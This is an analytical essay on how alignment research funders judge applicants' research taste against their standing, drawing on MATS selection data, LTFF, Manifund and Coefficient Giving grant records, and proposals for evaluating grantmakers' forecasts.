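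Ethan Perez gave a more informative reason for granting $100,000 to the AI strategy group Forethought. He said its work had led him and some of his collaborators to areas of research they hadn't considered. This is evidence of taste, because Forethought's choice of questions changed what other researchers worked on.

Mentors could also make their references easier to compare. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders, MATS recommended standardised mentor evaluations in the post *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Rating every trainee on the same scale would make it harder for a mentor to call them all exceptional.

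### Papers, citations and forum posts

A paper shows that an applicant can finish a project, but her mentor may have chosen the problem. Citations are even less useful, because a paper from last year has had little time to collect any. Applicants can also lengthen their publication lists by joining large teams or splitting one result into several papers. Judging applicants by their papers puts engineers at a disadvantage if their employers don't let them publish, and theorists if their ideas take a long time to develop.

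At the end of its winter 2023–24 programme for new researchers, MATS found that over 60% of its scholars considered their publication record an obstacle to their careers.

MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that publication record was the most consistent predictor of later publication among the things reviewers scored. Given one fellow who went on to publish and one who didn't, models based on the applications picked the one who published 72 to 78% of the time. The analysis tested the models on the same fellows it used to build them, so they would probably do worse with new applicants. The models also don't predict whether a fellow's papers will be worth writing.

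A study of American MD-PhD trainees is more discouraging. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that applicants' grades, scores and similar measures predicted neither their performance in the programme nor how much research they did later. This was true even when they compared the top fifth of applicants with the bottom fifth. At two institutions, including publications from the PhD didn't improve predictions of which trainees would end up in a research-oriented workplace. But the study covered only admitted applicants, and it measured research effort rather than quality.

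Forum posts can show more about taste than papers, because people use them to argue about which directions are promising before the results come in. When Oliver Habryka explained why the Long-Term Future Fund gave grants to Alexander Turner, he cited Turner's research and his useful contributions to online discussions and private conversations, though he doubted Turner's research direction (Bergal and colleagues). Anyone can post, which helps people without contacts. However, forum readers also reward confident writing and agreement with the regulars, and many company researchers can't discuss their work in public. Nobody seems to have tested whether good posts predict good research.

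### Work tests

For its 2026 summer cohort, MATS tried to test taste directly. Applicants for many of the empirical mentors had to evaluate a hypothetical research direction in an exercise about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results for 393 people:

| Grade on the taste test | Applicants | Share that mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
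| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated with AI tools | 24 | 12% |

This pattern is less impressive than it looks because the mentors seem to have seen the grades, and part of it may simply show that they used them. The fellows' own mentors had not yet rated them when the analysis came out, so the test has no record of predicting performance.

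The 24 applicants MATS caught cheating scored an average of 64.2 out of 100, almost exactly the same as those who exceeded expectations honestly. A funder can't know how many others cheated without being caught, but a live exercise would be harder to fake.

MATS also used a coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that successful applicants outscored unsuccessful ones 70 to 78% of the time in three cohorts. But among those who got in, the correlation between coding scores and mentors' ratings was close to zero (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02).

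MATS concluded that it should drop the test or rely on it less. That may be right, but we can't tell from these data how the rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose research ability depends equally on coding and on something unrelated to coding. Coding would then correlate with ability at 0.71 among all applicants, but at only 0.35 among the top 5% by ability, because anyone in that group who codes badly must be very good at the other thing. A test can therefore be useful for screening and still look nearly useless among the people who passed it, especially if the ratings are noisy.

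Different work tests also favour different people. Neel Nanda runs his own admissions process, based heavily on a research task. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that, of 23 of his trainees who also went through the regular process, 14 failed its central screen. The data don't show whether his task identifies people whose CVs understate their ability or the screen detects weaknesses that he misses.

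*My Neel Nanda MATS 10.0 application*, written by a successful applicant, recommends building on recent projects by Nanda's trainees. This is sensible advice if Nanda's taste is good, but it means that his task partly measures whether applicants share that taste. The applicant also wished they had spent two hours on each of four projects and then continued with the most promising one. A task that rewarded this approach would come much closer to testing judgement.

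A contest is a work test that anyone can enter. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran one in 2022 on how to get an AI system to report what it knows. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid for a research retreat for the winners because it presumed they were unusually likely to contribute to the field. Contests still favour people with free time, and the organisers choose the problem.

### Interviews, employers and universities

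Employers have studied work tests and interviews for much longer than alignment funders have. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, combined results from many kinds of jobs. They estimated these correlations with later job performance:

- 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers use a fixed scale
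- 0.33 for work samples
- 0.19 for unstructured interviews

With a correlation of 0.42, a candidate who interviews two standard deviations above average should perform about 0.84 standard deviations above average, so the interview is useful but far from decisive.

These numbers probably apply fairly well to execution, because a research engineer has to debug code and analyse data, and a good test can include both. They apply less well to taste, because the studies mostly used supervisors' ratings in ordinary jobs, where someone else decides what needs doing. An independent researcher has no supervisor, and it may take a year to find out whether she chose the right problem.

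A funder could easily copy the advantage of structure by asking every applicant about a project she abandoned and what evidence made her stop, then having two people score the answers separately before they talk. Applicants can rehearse a flattering story, so dated notes would help to check it. The question is also unfair to someone whose mentor or employer has always chosen her problems, since she may have excellent judgement but no such decision to describe.

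The name of an applicant's employer or university is the easiest signal to check, but the least direct. It shows that somebody else once selected her, usually for a different purpose, and the resources there may have improved her work. Funders who use it exclude able people who never had the money, visa or information to apply to those institutions.

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on something like this in early 2022, when it gave $200,000 to the three founders of Manifold, a forecasting site. Linchuan Zhang recommended the grant as an investment in the team, not in the site's idea, and described the founders as roughly Google-quality engineers. He later thought they had built the product remarkably fast, but by June 2023 he was more confused about the grant's total value. Manifold isn't an alignment project, but the case is relevant because he seems to have been right about how well the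 founders would execute, and that didn't tell him whether they were building the right thing.

### A small grant, then a larger one

Funders can also pay for a few months of work and then look at the results, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with Turner. In 2025 Joel Becker, a Manifund regrantor, gave $32,000 to Sean Peters, a software engineer who wanted to move into AI safety. Another $41,000 followed within a few months. Becker works at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities by how long human experts take to do the tasks the systems can complete. Peters and a colleague applied METR's method to hacking, using ten security professionals as the human comparison.

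Their group, Lyptus Research, published the results in April 2026 and asked for money to continue. It said that its research direction might turn out quite different from the ideas it listed. Becker recommended $100,000 and then another $50,000, about twice the two earlier grants combined.

Becker explained publicly that he found the work competent, its estimates of how long tasks take reasonable, and its write-up free of overclaiming. But he expected the newest AI models to be able to do all of its tasks already, and Peters admitted that the speed of progress had surprised him. Becker also called his own view "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", especially Nate Rush.

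Becker mostly praised the group's execution. Extending an established method to an important new area was a sensible choice of problem, but not a hard test of taste. Becker was still willing to leave the next direction to the group's taste. He had at first urged Lyptus to create much harder hacking tasks, but became less sure after another conversation with Rush.

People at METR can spot mistakes in this kind of work that most grantmakers would miss, so his colleagues' influence isn't a flaw in itself. But another funder shouldn't treat Becker's recommendation and Rush's good opinion as separate pieces of evidence. METR's staff may also overrate work that builds on their own.

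A trial grant produces new evidence about the applicant, which is its main advantage over the other substitutes. Applicants can game it, mostly by choosing a safe project that will look finished by the review. It also shuts out people who can't accept short contracts. Peters went over budget and covered the shortfall himself, which someone without savings couldn't have done.

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. But Manifund picked this example because it succeeded, and its regrantors have backed 201 projects in all. Someone would have to follow all 201 to find out whether first grants predict later research.

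### What is taste, and how fast can people learn it?

In *Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste* (2025), Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, describes taste as several abilities, including quick intuitions about what will work, a conceptual understanding of the field, a view of which problems matter, and well-placed conviction. A test like MATS's nanobot exercise might detect some of the conceptual understanding, but it can hardly show whether someone would stick with a good idea for months.

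He also argues that people learn some parts of taste faster than others. A researcher may find out the same day that an experiment was the wrong choice, but may need months to find out that a project was. If it takes six months to learn whether a project was a good choice, an applicant with two years of research experience has seen the results of about four choices. A mentor can react much sooner, but those reactions teach her the mentor's taste, including its mistakes.

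MATS scholars reported fewer obstacles to an alignment career after the winter 2023–24 programme than before it. Lack of mentorship and lack of experience with a particular research agenda were among the obstacles that shrank most. This suggests that even a short programme helps newcomers, but it doesn't show that they became better at choosing problems.

### Which signals repeat one another?

A strong application often contains a place at MATS, a letter from the MATS mentor, a paper from the MATS project and a job that the letter helped to secure. All four can follow from one mentor's decision to accept the applicant. Public praise can also influence other funders' decisions. Manifund thinks early comments from two of its regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise more money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

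Suppose each signal consists of taste plus an equal amount of noise. One signal then explains half the variation in taste, and four explain 80% if their noise is unrelated. If the noise in any two signals has a correlation of 0.8, because all four depend on the same few people, the four explain only 54%.

MATS's taste test seems to measure something its CV score doesn't, since the two had a correlation of just 0.03, although random numbers would be unrelated to the CV score too. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to predictions of whom mentors would rank raised their accuracy from 62% to 67%, but the improvement could be due to chance. Counting an applicant's AI safety courses, programmes and organisations did not improve the predictions. The taste test still needs to be checked against applicants' later research.

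Funders will usually learn most from evidence that doesn't depend on the applicant's mentor. This could be an exercise that assessors mark without seeing her name, a problem she chose after leaving the programme, or the opinion of a researcher who has used her results but barely knows her. A second reference letter from the mentor's group adds much less, even if its author is famous.

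## Do alignment funders reward taste or standing?

In alignment research, the people who write references often advise funders, make grants or receive them. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) while she worked for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. Bergal and colleagues list Austin Chen, a founder of the forecasting site Manifold, among that year's grantees, and he now makes grants through Manifund. Thomas Larsen and Nuño Sempere are also Manifund regrantors. Larsen has evaluated applications for LTFF, and Sempere wrote what seems to be the only published review of how LTFF's grants turned out.

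These overlaps could mean that funders reward whoever is already in the circle, or that people with good judgement tend to find one another.

### The case that funders reward standing

LTFF expected a significant fraction of its grants to go to people and organisations with a past relationship to its managers, according to a draft conflict-of-interest policy on which it asked for comments (*Request for feedback draft of a COI policy for the long term*). Under the draft, a manager had to stand aside if the applicant was a close relative or a romantic partner, including a partner from the past year. A manager could vote on a housemate's application if the fund disclosed the connection, and didn't have to mention an ordinary friendship. One commenter thought this was too lax. Practice seems to have become stricter, because a fund manager later said standing aside was very likely for housemates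 and probable for close friends.

Outsiders can't easily check how much these ties matter. Open Philanthropy used to publish its staff's relationships with grantees, but it generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some disclosures had intruded unnecessarily on people's privacy, and staff still had to tell whoever approved the grant about their relationships. According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, many of its staff are active in, or personally close to, organisations and communities that benefit from its grants.

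A funder can depend on connections without knowing the applicant, because it can defer to people who do. When the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington, asked the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for money, one recommender admitted to mainly deferring to people in Washington. If several funders consult the same few people, they may all reject an applicant those people don't think highly of.

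CAIP's director later looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, LTFF and SFF, and published a census on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. He found one clear expert in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience. Counting a borderline case as half an expert and minor experience as 15% of one, he got

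1 + (5 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.15) = 5.

He used a similar method to count the equivalent of 19 people with a background in academic-style research, or nearly four for every advocate. He found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a conventional foundation. Funders support about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance, and he thinks this is because researchers feel comfortable with other researchers.

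He had a reason to look for bias, since these funders had turned CAIP down. He worked from LinkedIn profiles and official biographies, focused on governance staff where he could, and left out SFF's anonymous recommenders. The bigger problem is that a funder of alignment research needs people who understand research, so the same figures could be a sign of competence. The census is better evidence of a preference for familiar kinds of work than of favouritism towards friends.

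Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, may soon rely more on whom its staff already know. It has closed an open call for proposals so that staff can spend more time headhunting people to fill gaps in the field, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. *What's wrong with grantmaking* points out that this approach assumes the grantmaker happens to know someone suitable. The open call let people apply even if the staff had never heard of them. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a planned public database of funding opportunities, similarly describes the established funders as well suited to repeat grantees and to opportunities already in their networks.

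### The case that funders reward taste

In its 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, Open Philanthropy defended taking advice from friends. It argued that a few enormous successes probably account for most of the good that philanthropy does, so a funder should be willing to back projects that are more than 90% likely to fail. The best of these projects may look bad to most experts at first. The few people who see their merit will often know one another and the grantmaker, who has sought out people with similar values and ways of reasoning. Open Philanthropy concluded that a rule against taking friends' advice would exclude some of the best ideas.

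The staff member who wrote the essay lived with friends from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. He conceded that when a grant is hard to separate from the relationships around it, there is a "greatly elevated risk" of losing objectivity. Staff were therefore supposed to disclose their ties to decision-makers, look for the best opposing arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. If many friends still favoured a grant and others showed little interest, he was prepared to recommend it.

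LTFF's managers had a more practical reason to let a manager help decide on a friend's application. In the discussion of the draft policy, the person who had posted it argued that often only one manager had the expertise to judge a technical proposal. If that manager stood aside, the fund would probably reject the proposal, and researchers would learn to avoid getting to know grantmakers. Another commenter replied that a manager could abstain and still tell the others what she knew. That seems a sensible compromise, though if she is the only expert, her advice may decide the outcome anyway.

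Stricter rules could also make standing more important. Open Philanthropy worried that when staff have to convince colleagues who know little about the subject, they recommend grants they can easily justify instead of the ones they think best. A grant to someone with a famous employer is easier to justify than one based on a feeling that an unknown researcher asks unusually good questions. Grantmakers can act on that feeling if their colleagues trust them.

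Some grants do look like bets on the recipient's judgement. Oliver Habryka backed Alexander Turner despite doubting his research direction, which suggests that he doesn't fund only people who agree with him. One forum user who looked through Open Philanthropy's technical grants found some well-known organisations, but also a few academics, most of whom the user didn't recognise. Open calls, such as the UK's Alignment Project, have also reached people outside the usual networks.

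Supporters can also cite the case of David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for protein design. Coefficient Giving was his first major philanthropic supporter, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. But Baker was already an established professor, so his success is little evidence that funders can find unknown talent.

A few successes can make up for many failures. Suppose one fund makes 100 grants that each have a 50% chance of producing something worth 1, and another makes 100 grants that each have a 5% chance of producing something worth 20. The first fund's expected total is 50 and the second's is 100, even though about 95 of the second fund's grants will probably fail.

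But a fund with bad taste would also have about 95 failures. Someone who checked 23 of the second fund's grants would have a 31% chance of finding no successes, and then couldn't tell it from a fund that had wasted all its money. So the argument gives funders a good reason to tolerate failure, but it can't reassure donors that a particular funder is choosing well.

### Critics who want opposite things

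CAIP's director wants funders to publish their scoring rubrics. When Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP, it mentioned doubts about the group's political aptitudes but gave no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell what would have changed the decision. He argues that people who have to score each criterion in writing will find it harder to favour an applicant simply because they like her. They could still override the total if they explained why.

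*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* makes nearly the opposite complaint about the same funder. The reviewer thinks Open Philanthropy relies too much on "legible signals of worthiness", such as credentials, and wants it to hire people who can judge unusual theoretical work on its merits. The review also criticises Manifund for picking regrantors who are too "high profile", and Schmidt Sciences for focusing on academics. It praises LTFF's taste and SFF's choices.

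These critics worry about different kinds of standing, and a funder could reduce the influence of one while increasing the influence of the other. A rubric would limit the influence of friendship but would tend to reward applicants with impressive CVs. Giving expert grantmakers more discretion would help people without credentials, provided the experts had heard of them.

The reviewer also judges regrantors' taste partly by whether they share the reviewer's views. Some of the regrantors the reviewer calls bad choices have views about AI risk that the reviewer considers badly mistaken. Someone from Manifund replied that judging regrantors by their grants would be fairer. That is reasonable, but people who disagree about which research matters will also disagree about which grants are good.

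### What each view predicts

The two explanations lead to different expectations about what happens to applicants:

| | If funders mainly reward taste | If funders mainly reward standing |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline grantees | Connected and unconnected grantees do equally well | Connected grantees do worse |
| Independent judges who don't see names | They prefer the grantees' work to rejected applicants' work | They see little difference |
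| Rejected applicants who find money elsewhere | They do worse than grantees | They do about as well |
| What best predicts a grant | The quality of past work | Past employers, mentors and acquaintances |

The first comparison has to focus on borderline cases because averages can hide favouritism. Suppose a funder rates applicants out of 10, and accepts friends who score at least 4 but strangers only if they score at least 6. If its friends are strong applicants, the ones it funds might average 8 and the strangers 7, so the funder would appear to be choosing its friends on merit. The double standard is visible only near the cutoffs, where the funder accepts friends who score 4 and rejects strangers who score 5.

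Even that comparison could understate the funder's favouritism, because connected grantees may get better advice and collaborators after the award, which would improve their results.

Agreement between judges is also hard to interpret. Seven of the eight projects that received the most from Manifund's regrantors in the 2025 cycle had money from more than one of them, but regrantors can read one another's reasons before giving, so their choices may not be independent. Insiders may agree because they share taste or because they share friends. SFF's recommenders discuss applicants with one another and still valued the Machine Intelligence Research Institute very differently, so at least some of them must have been wrong about it.

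### What the grant records can show

Public databases show who received money, how much and roughly what for. They don't list the people a funder turned down, the scores it gave or which grantees its staff knew, so outsiders can't make the first three comparisons in the table. When Bergal stepped down as LTFF's chair, she wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund operated.

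An outsider could make some progress on the fourth comparison by matching grantees with their earlier papers, employers and co-authors. *What holds AI safety together* mapped who wrote with whom on 200 AI safety papers. A commenter suspected that adding the papers listed by several organisations in the field would bring the total to 400 or 500. But without data on rejected applicants, even a complete map would show only that grantees are well connected, which wouldn't be evidence of favouritism if most applicants are too.

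Manifund's records reveal more than most because regrantors explain many of their decisions. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure and disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which appears to come from his own group of trainees. Other grants look more like help for people with little standing. Ryan Kidd gave $900 so that a student could present work at a conference, and two regrantors gave about $21,000 to someone identified only as "thebes". These entries don't show how many recipients of small grants were strangers to their funders.

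The best evidence on outcomes comes from Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. He searched online for the outcomes of 23 LTFF grants, worth about $804,000 in total, at least two years after the fund made them.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
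| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48% of the total, or 65% of those Sempere could assess. The six he couldn't assess aren't necessarily failures. When he followed up on some of the grants with little information online, some grantees seemed to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

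One of the successes was Robert Miles, who received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere pointed out that Miles also had other income, so the fund didn't deserve all the credit, and that nobody knew whether the viewers did anything useful as a result.

Sempere found that grantees did significantly better if they already had experience of the kind of work they applied to do. Another reader of his full, unpublished review added that people who had previously produced something valuable tended to do so again, and distinguished this from merely seeming prestigious. This is encouraging for funders who look at past work, but it shows what predicted success after the grant, not why the fund chose those grantees. The fund might have done better by giving experience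 more weight, unless it was accepting more failures among beginners in the hope of finding someone exceptional.

Sempere judged each grant against its own stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if plans had changed. A grant that did slightly better than expected would therefore fall in the same category as one that transformed the field, so the table can't be used to test the claim that a few big successes make up for all the other grants. He also had no rejected applicants to compare with. Of the 28 grants in the two rounds, he left out five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest, which is hard for evaluators to avoid in such a small field.

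### Does the HHMI result carry over?

The study of HHMI investigators tested the terms on which scientists worked, not how well a jury had chosen them. It therefore couldn't show that alignment funders recognise taste, even if their grantees closely resembled HHMI's.

Alignment funders mostly reward neither. HHMI's scientists typically had several highly cited papers and years of experience running a laboratory, while many alignment grantees are still looking for their first independent result. Open Philanthropy reported that it had often heard advice to back the best people instead of the best ideas, but found people very difficult to evaluate reliably, especially those without much of a track record.

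The terms differ even more. HHMI's scientists outperformed the R01 grantees only after four or five years, whereas most LTFF grants with a stated length lasted a year or less, much shorter than even the R01s. If the HHMI result applies to these researchers at all, it is an argument against the way funders have been supporting them. An independent researcher who has to show results within months has good reason to choose a safe project, even if she is formally free to choose any project.

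HHMI also held demanding reviews later on, while alignment funders tend to assess results less formally. Davis (2018), writing for Open Philanthropy, argued that it had less to gain from focusing on grantees' accountability because it was looking for hits. LTFF did in effect review people who applied for more money.

A strict review also needs a standard for judging research. HHMI could ask eminent biologists whether someone's five best papers were important, and the economists could count citations. But alignment researchers disagree about whether whole lines of work are useful. A panel of them might renew people for sharing its views, and a citation count might reward work that is popular with AI companies but does little for safety. Longer awards would give researchers more freedom, but funders would still have to judge who had used it well.

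The result is most likely to carry over to the field's few established researchers, who have succeeded with several different problems they chose themselves. A funder could offer them five years of support, a lenient first review, and funding that tapers off gradually if it isn't renewed. The speed of AI progress makes a long commitment riskier, because a researcher's judgement may become outdated. It also makes freedom to change direction more valuable, because a plan written today may concern models that nobody will be using in two years.

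### Cheaper ways to find out

Researchers could use LTFF's old records to answer some of these questions. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average score passed a threshold, so researchers could compare applicants just above the threshold with those just below. By Bergal and colleagues' figures, the fund rejected roughly 550 applications in the 16 months they cover.

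The threshold also changed, from between 2.0 and 2.5 to a higher level at the end of 2022, because money was short, and later stood at 2.9. An application that scored 2.7 would have been funded before the change but not at the later threshold. Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28% of the fund's earlier 2022 grants would have missed the new threshold. Comparing those grantees with later applicants who had similar scores but got nothing would show how much the money mattered. The comparison would be imperfect, because the field changed quickly in those years and rejected applicants also found it harder to get money elsewhere.

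Such a study would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 35% one. At an hour per person, a search like Sempere's would take one evaluator about two months. The evaluator should come from outside the field's usual circle and see only the work, with names removed where possible. EA Funds could publish only the totals to protect people's privacy.

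New funders can collect better evidence from the start by recording forecasts. Before each decision, the grantmaker would write down the chance of a specific result, such as a researcher outside the applicant's group building on her work within two years. A second grantmaker who didn't know the applicant would do the same. They would have to make forecasts for every applicant and track the results for those they rejected as well as those they funded.

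The fund could then score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If an applicant succeeds, someone who gave her a 70% chance scores 0.09, and someone who gave her 50% scores 0.25. If grantmakers who know the applicants have lower scores over many applications, they are learning something useful from knowing them. If they expect 70% of their friends to succeed and only 50% do, they are too generous to their friends. Both could be true, in which case the fund should keep listening to them but adjust for their optimism.

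Scoring grantmakers' predictions against a simple forecast based on CVs would show whether grantmakers know anything about applicants beyond their standing. These scores would mostly measure skill at predicting ordinary success, because exceptional results are too rare to test quickly. A fund could partly make up for this by asking grantmakers to pick the tenth of applicants they expect to do best, then checking after three years.

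The simplest step would be to record whether anyone involved in a decision knew the applicant, and how well. Coefficient Giving already requires staff to disclose relevant relationships internally, so it could publish approval rates and later results separately for connected and unconnected applicants without naming anyone.
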